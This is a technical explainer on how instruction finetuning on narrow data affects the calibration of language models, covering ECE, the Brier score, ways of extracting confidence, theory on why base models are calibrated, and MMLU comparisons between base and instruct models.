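# How instruction finetuning on narrow data affects the calibration of language models

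## What is calibration, and how is it measured in a language model?

A language model's calibration is how closely its confidence in its answers matches how often they are correct. If a model gives 70% confidence to each of a thousand answers and about 700 are right, it is calibrated at that level. Base models, which have only been trained to predict text, tend to be fairly well calibrated. Developers turn them into assistants by finetuning them on a far smaller set of instructions and conversations. The finetuned model usually gets more questions right but is overconfident, meaning that its confidence exceeds its accuracy.

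Calibration matters because people and software act on a model's confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of automated diagnosis, where a system should hand a patient over to a doctor when its confidence is low. A system that is 97% confident in nearly every diagnosis will almost never hand a patient over, however often it is wrong.

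### From next-token prediction to the instruct model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j))

Here z(k) is the logit of token k, and the sum runs over all tokens j. Suppose the text is a four-option question, so only the tokens A, B, C and D matter, and their logits are 2, 1, 0 and 0. Softmax gives A a probability of 61%, B 22%, and C and D 8% each. If every logit doubles, A rises to 85%. A model can become overconfident in this way, because confidence has risen by 24 points while the top answer, and therefore accuracy, is unchanged.

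In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of a large and varied body of text. The penalty at each position, called the cross-entropy loss, is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied models that had been trained on 850 billion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions.

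Instruction finetuning, also known as supervised finetuning or SFT, continues training the model on pairs of instructions and responses. For example, the user asks for the capital of Australia, and the assistant replies "The capital of Australia is Canberra". The loss is still cross-entropy, usually counted only on the assistant's words. Finetuning datasets are much smaller than the pretraining text. Alpaca, one of the datasets used in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), contains 52,000 instruction–response pairs, all written by an OpenAI model. Such data are narrow, meaning that they cover few tasks, styles, topics or languages compared with the pretraining text.

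Most assistants then go through preference training, which trains them to give the kinds of responses that people, or a model used in their place, prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Post-training means all training after pretraining, and the released model is the instruct model.

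### The definition, and a hundred questions

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration by the condition

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

A language model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives confidence p, the share that are right is p. This depends on the population of questions as well as the model, so the same model can be calibrated on trivia and overconfident on law.

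No finite test can check this condition exactly, because confidence varies continuously and few answers share precisely the same value. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, very often ten bins of equal width. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

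N is the number of answers, n(b) is the number in bin b, acc(b) is the share of those that are right, and conf(b) is the model's average confidence in them. The best possible score is zero.

The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence f(i) in an answer and the outcome o(i), which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier = (1 / N) × Σ (f(i) − o(i))²

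Lower values are better for both the Brier score and cross-entropy. Both are proper losses, meaning that the expected penalty is lowest when the model outputs the true probabilities. ECE lacks this property.

In a hypothetical example, a model answers the same 100 questions before and after finetuning, and its answers fall into two groups each time.

| Model | Confidence | Questions | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
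|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.55 | 60 | 33 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Base | 0.90 | 40 | 36 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Finetuned | 0.75 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Finetuned | 0.97 | 80 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.22 |

The base model gets 69 questions right and its ECE is 0. The finetuned model gets 72 right, and its ECE is 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.22 = 0.206. Accuracy rises by 3 points, while average confidence rises from 0.69 to 0.926. The Brier score worsens from 0.185 to 0.241.

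Someone who accepts every answer with a confidence of at least 0.90 would accept 40 answers from the base model, 4 of them wrong, and 80 from the finetuned model, 20 of them wrong. The error rate among accepted answers rises from 10% to 25%, even though the finetuned model is the better one.

A reliability diagram shows the same thing graphically, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The base model's two points, (0.55, 0.55) and (0.90, 0.90), are on the diagonal, while the finetuned model's points, (0.75, 0.60) and (0.97, 0.75), are below it. Guo and colleagues point out that a plain diagram doesn't show how many answers each point represents, and a large dip may come from only a few questions. *Trained on Tokens,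 Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding a histogram of confidences along the bottom of its diagrams and a cross at the average confidence and accuracy.

The exact zero in the example is artificial. On 100 questions, a perfectly calibrated model with the base model's confidences would typically score an ECE of about 0.05 by chance, so small differences in ECE on small test sets are weak evidence of a difference in calibration.

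### Four ways to read a model's confidence

Researchers have to extract a model's confidence before they can measure its calibration, and their choice of method can change how well calibrated the model appears.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to use the probabilities it assigns to answer letters. The prompt shows a question with lettered options and ends where the answer letter should come, and the researcher records the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. Kadavath and colleagues stress that the prompt must show the options. Otherwise, the probability of one answer is split among its paraphrases, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", although both are right. The method requires access to the model's probabilities and suits only questions with a fixed list of answers.

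P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced, also works for open questions. The model is given a question and a proposed answer and has to label the answer true or false. Its confidence is the probability it assigns to the token for "true". The proposed answer can come from the test's list of answers or from the model itself. Judging its own samples is harder for the model because they tend to lie close to its boundary between plausible and implausible. On short-answer tasks, its judgement improved when the prompt also included several other answers it had sampled for the same question.

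Repeated sampling measures confidence by having the model answer the same question many times in its own words. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 responses per question at temperature 1, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. They then grouped the responses by meaning, so that "Paris", "It's Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris count as one answer. For open trivia, a second language model did the grouping. If 35 of the 50 responses mean Paris, the semantic confidence is 0.70, and the model is scored on whether that most common answer is right. This is the most natural way to measure confidence in free text, but it takes the most compute. It is also coarse with few samples, since ten responses can only give confidence in steps of 0.1.

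Verbalised confidence can be read from the model's text alone. The prompt asks for either a percentage or a phrase from a list. If it asks for a phrase, researchers must decide what number each phrase stands for. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) spaces seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high", evenly between 0 and 1, which is reasonable but not the only option. If the prompt asks for a percentage, models tend to give the same few numbers. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six recent models for a whole number from 0 to 100, and each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. GPT-5.2 gave 95 more often than any other number, and it was right 85% of the time when it did.

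### Calibrated and useless

A model can have an ECE of 0 even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 25% to every option of every four-option question, so its confidence is the same for every answer. It is right a quarter of the time whichever letter it picks, so its confidence matches its accuracy exactly. Its ECE of 0 is the same as the base model's in the example and far lower than that of the finetuned model, which gets 72% of its questions right.

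What it lacks is resolution, the spread in accuracy between answers of different confidence. Meteorologists long ago split the Brier score into three parts, a decomposition that Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) apply to language models in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy a. Uncertainty is a × (1 − a), which depends only on the share of answers that are right.

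| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0.0294 | 0.2139 | 0.1845 |
| Finetuned | 0.0432 | 0.0036 | 0.2016 | 0.2412 |
| Always 25% | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

The finetuned model has lost most of its resolution along with its calibration. Replacing the confidence in each of its two groups with that group's true accuracy, 0.60 or 0.75, would bring the ECE back to 0 but leave the resolution at 0.0036. Another common measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5, the base model 0.70, and the finetuned model 0.56.

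The last row of the table also shows a problem with the Brier score. The useless model gets a better Brier score than the finetuned one because answers that are right a quarter of the time are easier to forecast than answers that are right 72% of the time. Brier scores are safe to compare only when accuracy is similar or is reported with them.

Both problems appear in real measurements. Ghosh and colleagues compared ways of reading confidence on 842 questions, of which Qwen2.5 models got about 28% right. Verbalised confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among ten sampled answers (0.033 against 0.068). But sampling had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171), so choosing by ECE alone would have meant picking the less informative signal. The verbalised scores, apparently after a recalibration step, stayed near the overall accuracy and never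 went above 0.50 in nine of ten combinations of model and task, which makes them similar to the 25% model.

The opposite problem appears in *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of calibration across languages. A Llama 3 model had its worst ECE in Chinese, 0.42, yet its Brier score there, 0.196, was nearly its best outside English. Confidence of 0.42 in answers that are almost all wrong leaves a gap of 0.42 between confidence and accuracy, but a squared penalty of only about 0.18. The study advises against interpreting calibration figures where accuracy is at or below chance, which seems right.

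### Why ECE figures from different papers rarely compare

The measured ECE depends on the number of bins. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.62 to 50 answers, of which 36 are right, and 0.68 to another 50, of which 29 are right. Ten equal-width bins put all 100 answers together, with an average confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.65, so the ECE is 0. Twenty bins separate the two groups, each of which is off by 0.10, so the ECE is 0.10. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data, binning can hide calibration error but cannot add to it. With limited data, narrow bins make the estimate noisier. For a given size of error, the signal-to-noise ratio falls with the square root of the number of bins, so using four times as many bins halves it. A measured ECE can therefore be too low or too high, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability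 calibration metrics* (2025) also notes.

The choice of bins affects ECE more when a model states its confidence, because many answers then share a few round numbers. Dai and Wang computed ECE in three ways for the same set of GPT-5.2 answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. It was 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins that each held the same number of answers.

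Several methods try to fix the problems with binning in calibration error, and each produces a different metric. Bins with equal numbers of predictions give less biased estimates than bins of equal width, according to *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025). *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECESweep, which sets the number of bins as high as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.

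*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) introduces SmoothECE to address a different flaw, which is that ECE can jump when confidences cross the edge of a bin. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 and half are right, its ECE is 0. If the right answers move to 0.501 and the wrong ones to 0.499, they fall into different bins and the ECE becomes 0.499, although the confidences have barely changed. SmoothECE averages over neighbouring confidences before it measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues fixed the width of that averaging at 0.05 to keep their figures close to those from ordinary bins of that width.

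ECE also depends on which answers are scored. Some researchers score only the model's top answer, while others score all four options. Suppose a model gives 97% to its top answer and 1% to each of the rest, and its top answer is right 75% of the time. Its ECE is 0.22 on top answers alone but 0.11 over all four options, because the low-confidence options have smaller gaps and pull the average down. Kadavath and colleagues use both methods in one paper, scoring only top answers for their ECE and all options for their charts.

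Measured calibration also depends on the prompt. Researchers often place a few solved examples before the question, and Kadavath and colleagues found that base models were better calibrated with five examples than with none. With no examples, P(True) for a model's own answers was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. A base model may need examples to pick up the format, so how it compares with an instruct model depends partly on how many it gets.

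| Study | Confidence from | Answers scored in ECE | Error measure | Examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | Answer letter, P(True) | Top answer | 10 equal-count bins | 0 to 20 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Token probability | Top answer | 10 equal-width bins | 5 on MMLU |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | 50 samples | Most common answer | SmoothECE, width 0.05 | 5 |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Answer letter, P(True), verbalised | All four options | 10 equal-width bins | 0 |
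| Dai and Wang | Verbalised | The answer given | 10 equal-width bins by default | 0 |

Comparisons within a single study are much more reliable. Dai and Wang also tried shorter confidence scales, and the scale from 0 to 20 had the lowest ECE whether they used ten, fifteen or twenty bins. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, calibration was worse in other languages than in English at every bin count from 5 to 25. Evidence about finetuning is therefore most reliable when it compares a model before and after finetuning, using the same questions, prompt and measure. A difference of 0.03 between two separate papers may be due only to binning, since GPT-5.2's ECE differed by that much (0.082 versus 0.051) when the same answers were binned differently.

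## Why are base models calibrated at all?

Base models are often well calibrated, even though developers train them only to predict the next token, not to report their confidence. The best available explanation starts with cross-entropy being a proper loss, but it also depends on the size and variety of the pretraining text and on whether the model can tell in advance how it is likely to answer. Finetuning on narrow data changes the text the model is trained on, but not the loss.

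### What the loss rewards

Suppose that passages of a certain kind continue with the word "Canberra" 60% of the time. If a model gives "Canberra" the probability p, and we treat everything else as one alternative, its expected cross-entropy loss on those passages is

L(p) = −0.6 × log p − 0.4 × log(1 − p)

The slope of this curve, −0.6/p + 0.4/(1 − p), is zero only at p = 0.6, where the loss is 0.673. At p = 0.7 the loss is 0.696, and at p = 0.97 it is 1.421. Extreme overconfidence raises the loss sharply because the passages that continue differently then carry a very large penalty. The same calculation shows that the loss is lowest when p equals the true frequency, whatever that frequency is, which is why cross-entropy is a proper loss.

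A single passage, however, continues in only one way, so the loss on it is lowest when the model gives the actual next word a probability of 100%. A model that goes over a small dataset many times can approach this by memorising it, and its probabilities on new text may get worse as its training loss falls. Memorising is difficult in pretraining because the model sees most passages about once, so it can only do well by learning frequencies that hold across many similar passages. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) point out in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that lowering the training loss on such massive datasets is effectively the same as lowering the loss on unseen text.

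A base model learns frequencies in text, which can differ from frequencies in the world. If 80% of the passages on some subject repeat a misconception, the loss is lowest when the model assigns the misconception a probability of 80%.

### Why a proper loss isn't enough

Training can only find the best predictor that the model can represent, and that predictor may be miscalibrated. Błasiok and colleagues show this with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to data. In their example, two equally common groups of points lie on a line, the first spread evenly between −3 and 1 and the second between −1 and 3. Where they overlap, from −1 to 1, a point is equally likely to come from either group, so the right probability is 50%. But the best-fitting curve's probability for the second group climbs from about 19% to 81% across the overlap. Of the points given a 75% chance of being in the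 second group, only 50% are.

Replacing every 75% with 50% would lower the loss, but logistic regression cannot make that replacement. Błasiok and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper loss (one that only the true probability minimises), a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its outputs would lower its expected loss. If predictions of 75% come true 75% of the time, then 75% is already the best number for those cases. If they come true 50% of the time, replacing them with 50% lowers the loss.

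A calibrated model can therefore be far from the best possible model, as long as no correction of this kind would lower its loss. Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version, which considers only smooth corrections that a neural network could carry out with a few extra layers. If a model has a calibration error of 0.1, on a measure that doesn't jump when a prediction crosses a bin edge, then some smooth correction would lower its squared loss by at least 0.01.

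### Reweighting whole answers

These results concern predictors that output a probability directly. A language model instead outputs text, and its confidence in an answer is spread over many possible wordings. Nakkiran and colleagues extended the argument to language models in November 2025.

In their example, a model has a semantic confidence of 70% on some set of questions, but its most common answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by making every wording of that answer less likely whenever its confidence is 70%. Multiplying the probability of each wording by 0.64 and rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1 lowers the confidence to 60% and reduces the expected loss by 0.023 per question.

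A general formula shows why this always works. Take all the questions on which the model's top answer has confidence c, and let a be its accuracy on them. Multiplying the probability of every wording of the top answer by e^t and rescaling changes the expected loss by

ΔL(t) = log(1 − c + c × e^t) − a × t

At t = 0, the change in loss is zero and the slope is c − a, confidence minus accuracy. The curve is convex, so if confidence equals accuracy, no value of t can lower the loss. If confidence is higher than accuracy, a slightly negative t lowers the loss, and if confidence is lower, a slightly positive t does.

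Nakkiran and colleagues prove this in Theorem 7 for any model and any set of questions. A model's confidence in its top answer is perfectly calibrated if and only if no reweighting of this kind, with a separate t for each level of confidence, would lower its expected loss. The theorem also holds for any way of grouping responses, such as by meaning, first letter or language, and a model may be calibrated for one grouping and miscalibrated for another. A second version covers models that are only approximately calibrated.

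Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a simpler version of the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They split all texts by whether the model gives them a probability above some threshold. If 70% of the model's own output falls above the threshold but only 60% of real text does, scaling down the probabilities above it would lower the loss, and the slope is again the gap of 0.10. This check is weaker than ECE because it uses a single threshold, so a model can pass it and still be miscalibrated among the texts on either side.

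### Does pretraining remove these errors?

Theorem 7 leaves open whether a trained model still has reweightings that would lower its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining leaves none that the model could easily learn. Błasiok and colleagues had proposed this assumption for neural networks in general. One of their reasons is that developers could add a few layers to a network to make a simple correction, so if the network still needed one, they would have missed an obvious improvement.

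The assumption is plausible but not always true. Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of 2017 were badly overconfident, although developers trained them with cross-entropy too. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to training practice. Developers of image classifiers care about the error rate and often continue training while the loss on unseen images rises, whereas developers of language models watch the loss on unseen text and stop before it rises.

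It is also unclear which reweightings are easy for a language model, because it writes one token at a time. To make an answer less likely, it has to adjust its very first token, before any answer has appeared. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" 70% as the capital of Australia and "Sydney" 30%, and a reweighting should bring Canberra down to 60%. The model can start its reply in three ways:

| First word | Probability | Chance that the reply ends up naming Canberra | Probability after reweighting |
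|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 35% | 100% | 30% |
| It's | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Sydney | 15% | 0% | 20% |

After "It's", the model must also lower the chance of "Canberra" from 70% to 60%. The total is then 30% + 50% × 60% = 60%, as intended. To compute these changes, the model needs its original token probabilities, its overall confidence in Canberra at the start, and the chance of ending up at Canberra after each possible next word. Theorem 10 proves that these are enough, and that the remaining arithmetic is simple. But it only shows that a model could represent the reweighting compactly, not that training would find it.

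| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Calibration is equivalent to no reweighting by confidence lowering the loss | Full proof (Theorem 7) |
| Pretraining leaves no easily learned reweighting unused | Conjecture, with a proof of a weaker claim |
| Reweightings are easy to learn if the model can predict its own answers | Conjecture, with a proof that they are easy to represent (Theorem 10) |
| Base models that can predict their own answers are calibrated on familiar data | Conjecture that combines the other three, with experimental support |

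### Two conditions

The account of Nakkiran and colleagues therefore applies to a model trained with cross-entropy only under two conditions.

The model must be able to predict its own distribution of answers before it starts writing, but it doesn't need to know which answer is right. For the question about Australia, it only needs to represent that it will say Canberra about 70% of the time and Sydney about 30%. Researchers can check this without an answer key, which makes the theory easier to test.

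The test questions must also resemble the training data. Strictly, the theory covers only the distribution the model was trained on, and no developer pretrains a model only on trivia. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining text is so broad that a base model behaves as if its training had included the common test sets. The model must also be able to tell test sets apart to be calibrated on several at once, since it may need to lower its confidence on one and raise it on another.

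This second condition is vaguer because nobody has specified how close the resemblance must be. Nakkiran and colleagues name TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, as a dataset that fails it. Yet Kadavath and colleagues had found large base models well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the prompt showed lettered options. This result doesn't contradict the theory, which permits miscalibration on unfamiliar data but doesn't require it. But because researchers can only judge the resemblance by eye, they can easily explain away miscalibration by calling the data unfamiliar.

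### Testing the first condition with small adapters

Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether models that can predict their own answers are better calibrated. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains only a small set of added ones. If training so few weights is enough to make a model predict its own answers, the prediction must have been easy to learn.

The researchers used five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Each model answered every question 50 times in each of three styles: a bare answer, a full sentence, and chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning first. For each of the 15 combinations of model and style, the researchers extracted the final answers and trained a LoRA adapter to produce them directly from the question. If a model answered a problem with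 18 thirty times and 24 twenty times, the adapter had to learn to assign 60% probability to 18 and 40% to 24, regardless of which was correct.

They then measured each adapter's loss on 2,000 held-out questions and subtracted the lowest loss any predictor could achieve, given how much the model's answers varied. Combinations with a small remainder also had a small calibration error. Both were large only for the combinations with chain-of-thought and for the smallest model answering in full sentences.

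This is what the theory predicts, but the test covers only one dataset and one family of models. Much of the pattern also comes from the contrast between chain-of-thought and the other two styles, which differ from it in other ways too, such as response length. The small model's failure on full sentences helps because it links poor prediction to poor calibration without any chain-of-thought.

Chain-of-thought breaks the first condition because the model usually can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the problem, which is also why the reasoning is useful.

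The resulting errors can be underconfidence as well as overconfidence. On GSM8K, base models with chain-of-thought were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the 50 samples. When the same models answered the same problems immediately, they were less accurate but well calibrated, so mathematics itself didn't cause the underconfidence. In the paper's more than 650 evaluations of base and instruct models, nearly all base models that answered without chain-of-thought were well calibrated.

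### Earlier evidence from base models

Researchers had observed calibrated base models well before they had this explanation. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters on the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests, and several other benchmarks. When the prompt listed lettered answer options, the largest models were well calibrated on almost all of these tests, including LogiQA, a set of logic questions that were hard for the models. Calibration almost always improved with model size.

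The same experiments showed that this calibration could be fragile. Replacing the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above" lowered accuracy and made calibration much worse. Even the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose that option too rarely, and showing it 20 solved examples didn't help. A model can compare concrete options well without being able to judge whether all of them are wrong. The largest model did better when labeling a single proposed answer true or false, although it was overconfident when its probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

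In 2023, Zhu and colleagues tracked calibration during pretraining. They used Pythia, a family of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. The models had to predict the next token at a random point in a text, predict the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answer MMLU questions.

On ordinary text, every model had an ECE below 0.1, and size made little difference. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training on so much diverse text makes it hard for a model to become overconfident about common text. On names, larger models were both more accurate and better calibrated. On MMLU, all eight models scored barely above chance, yet ECE fell steadily with size because the larger models gave lower confidence to their guesses. This is a real improvement in calibration, but it resembles giving 25% to every option, which is calibrated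 but useless for choosing an answer.

The researchers also tested saved copies of the 1.4-billion-parameter model from different points in training. On ordinary text, ECE fell early and then stayed low while accuracy kept rising. This fits the later theory well, since calibration only requires that no simple correction would help, which can be true of a half-trained model. On names, the earliest copies were almost never right at any level of confidence. On MMLU, accuracy hardly moved while calibration improved, until ECE rose again in the final copy. Zhu and colleagues thought this might be overfitting but had no later copies to test.

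More recent models show the same general pattern. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured ECEs of about 0.04 to 0.10 on MMLU for the base versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also describes base models as reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks.

### Why base models may need examples

A base model can look badly calibrated if the prompt doesn't make clear what kind of reply should follow. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, tested Llama and Llama 2 base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on seven tasks, first with no solved examples in the prompt and then with five. On MMLU without examples, the models were underconfident. They gave most of their probability to other ways of starting a reply, which left little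 for the answer letters.

He and colleagues separate two kinds of uncertainty:

P(answer letter) = P(answer letter | reply starts with a letter) × P(reply starts with a letter)

If a model replies with a letter only 20% of the time, and chooses B in 70% of those replies, the measured probability of B is 14%. The 70% may be perfectly calibrated, but the measured confidence is far too low. The 14% may even be correct under the training loss, because a question on a web page can also be followed by an explanation, a hint or another question.

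Five solved examples raised the probability that the model would reply with a letter to nearly 1, and its confidence was well calibrated. When the options had the form "(A)" and the researchers measured the probabilities just after an opening bracket, the results with and without examples were much closer together. Both findings suggest that the examples mainly teach the model the format and don't change its uncertainty about the answer.

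Some base models don't need solved examples in the prompt to be well calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report low ECEs without them, perhaps because their prompt made the format clear enough or because newer models have seen more text in that format.

### What the theory implies for finetuning

Instruction finetuning also uses cross-entropy, so Nakkiran and colleagues extend their prediction to it. But the prediction only applies to data like the training data, which is now a much smaller body of text. A model finetuned on conversations should be calibrated on similar conversations, meaning that it gives each kind of reply about as often as the people or models that wrote the data would. The prediction doesn't cover trivia quizzes or law exams if the finetuning data contain nothing like them. The model may keep some of its earlier calibration on those questions, but the finetuning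 loss no longer corrects its errors there.

Even for similar conversations, the argument holds only if the model has a low loss on unseen examples. A developer who repeats a small dataset until the model memorises it is in much the same position as the developers of those overconfident image classifiers.

*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) similarly treats the finetuning data as the familiar distribution and the benchmark as an unfamiliar one. Drawing on earlier theory, it suggests that a model may need diverse internal representations of its prompts to stay both accurate and calibrated on unfamiliar data, and that finetuning can make these representations less diverse.

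Cross-entropy training on narrow data can produce calibration that doesn't transfer. Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to their models and finetuned them to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, using only trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. On new TriviaQA questions, the largest models' predictions were very well calibrated. Calibration was often poor on arithmetic, programming and LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a story passage.

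Broader training data largely solved the problem. Training the 52-billion-parameter model on all four tasks improved its Brier score from 0.431 to 0.108 on LAMBADA and from 0.194 to 0.042 on arithmetic. Some of this gain came from better separation of right from wrong answers, but on LAMBADA the model also stopped making the uniformly low predictions that had hurt its calibration.

The added output is different from the probabilities with which a model chooses its answers, so this is only an analogy for instruction finetuning. The models trained only on trivia also tended to be underconfident on other kinds of questions. Unfamiliar questions can explain why calibration fails after finetuning, but not why finetuned models are usually overconfident.

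## How much does calibration change between a base model and its instruct version?

Post-training usually makes a language model a little more accurate and much more overconfident. In one recent set of model pairs, the average ECE on MMLU rose from 0.06 to 0.19, and in another it rose from 0.02 to 0.17. Average accuracy rose by less than 4 percentage points in both. The size of the change varies widely. Some instruct models are only slightly worse calibrated than their base models, while one assigns nearly 100% confidence to all its answers and gets 42% of them wrong.

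### The comparisons of 2023

The best-known result is from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), in which GPT-4's ECE on a subset of MMLU rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after. OpenAI calculated ECE over all four answer options, so GPT-4's top answers alone may have had a calibration error above 0.074.

*Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested Google's PaLM and its instruction-finetuned version, Flan-PaLM, on open questions. It measured confidence in several ways, including the probability of the model's written answer and repetition, the share of ten sampled answers that matched the model's most likely one. For PaLM, repetition had a lower ECE than answer probability both on unambiguous questions that people had typed into Google (0.103 against 0.141) and on TriviaQA (0.052 against 0.205). Sampling remained more reliable after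 instruction finetuning, and Cole and colleagues found it especially effective for the finetuned models. This suggests that finetuning harms the calibration of answer probability more than that of agreement between samples.

In a broader comparison, He et al. paired Llama with Vicuna, a version of Llama finetuned on conversations between users and ChatGPT, and Llama 2 with Llama-2-Chat, which Meta also trained with RLHF. The seven tasks covered commonsense reasoning (HellaSwag and OpenBookQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), logic (LogiQA), academic subjects (MMLU), toxic comments (CivilComments) and film reviews (IMDB). Every instruct model, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, had a higher average ECE across the tasks than its base model. In larger models, the accuracy gap between the two versions shrank or reversed, but the calibration gap stayed large.

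The exceptions came from prompts without solved examples, where the instruct model had the lower ECE on some tasks because the lack of examples left the base model underconfident. Adding five examples usually improved calibration for the base models but not for the instruct models. On HellaSwag, the instruct models were well calibrated only without examples. A comparison without examples can therefore understate how much post-training changes calibration.

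He and colleagues also give the ECE of the largest Llama-2-Chat model for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The average is 0.17, but the values range from 0.05 in high-school government and politics to 0.37 in moral scenarios. Marketing is at 0.06, professional law at 0.31 and virology at 0.35. Some subjects have only about a hundred questions, so individual values are noisy, but chance can't explain a range this wide. How well this model's confidence matches its accuracy therefore depends on the subject.

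### Six model pairs on MMLU

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues provide the clearest recent comparison. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families in three ways: the base model with a plain prompt, the instruct model with the same plain prompt, and the instruct model with its chat template. Because the first two tests use identical prompts, any difference between them must come from the models' weights. In all three tests, confidence is the probability the model assigns to the answer letter.

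| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, instruct | Accuracy, instruct with template | ECE, base | ECE, instruct | ECE, instruct with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 68.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 78.6% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 69.8% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 82.1% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
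| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 57.0% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Mean | 68.1% | 71.8% | 72.9% | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

With the plain prompt, post-training raised mean accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and mean ECE by 13.1 points. The chat template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write these changes with a percent sign, but they are differences in percentage points. Post-training more than tripled the mean ECE.

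ECE rose in all six pairs, but by very different amounts. With the plain prompt, it rose by 0.022 for the larger Llama model and 0.322 for the smaller Gemma model. The median increase was 0.097 and the mean was 0.131, with the smaller Gemma model contributing about 40% of the six increases combined. Six pairs from three developers are enough to show that a large increase is common, but the mean is a poor guide to how much ECE will rise for any particular model.

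The increase in ECE also has little relation to the gain in accuracy. Gemma 3 27B gained only 1.4 points of accuracy, but its ECE rose by 0.120. Llama 3.1 70B gained 4.6 points and had the smallest increase in ECE.

### Top answers or all four options?

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their scores as covering the probabilities of all four options, but their figures fit a calculation on top answers alone.

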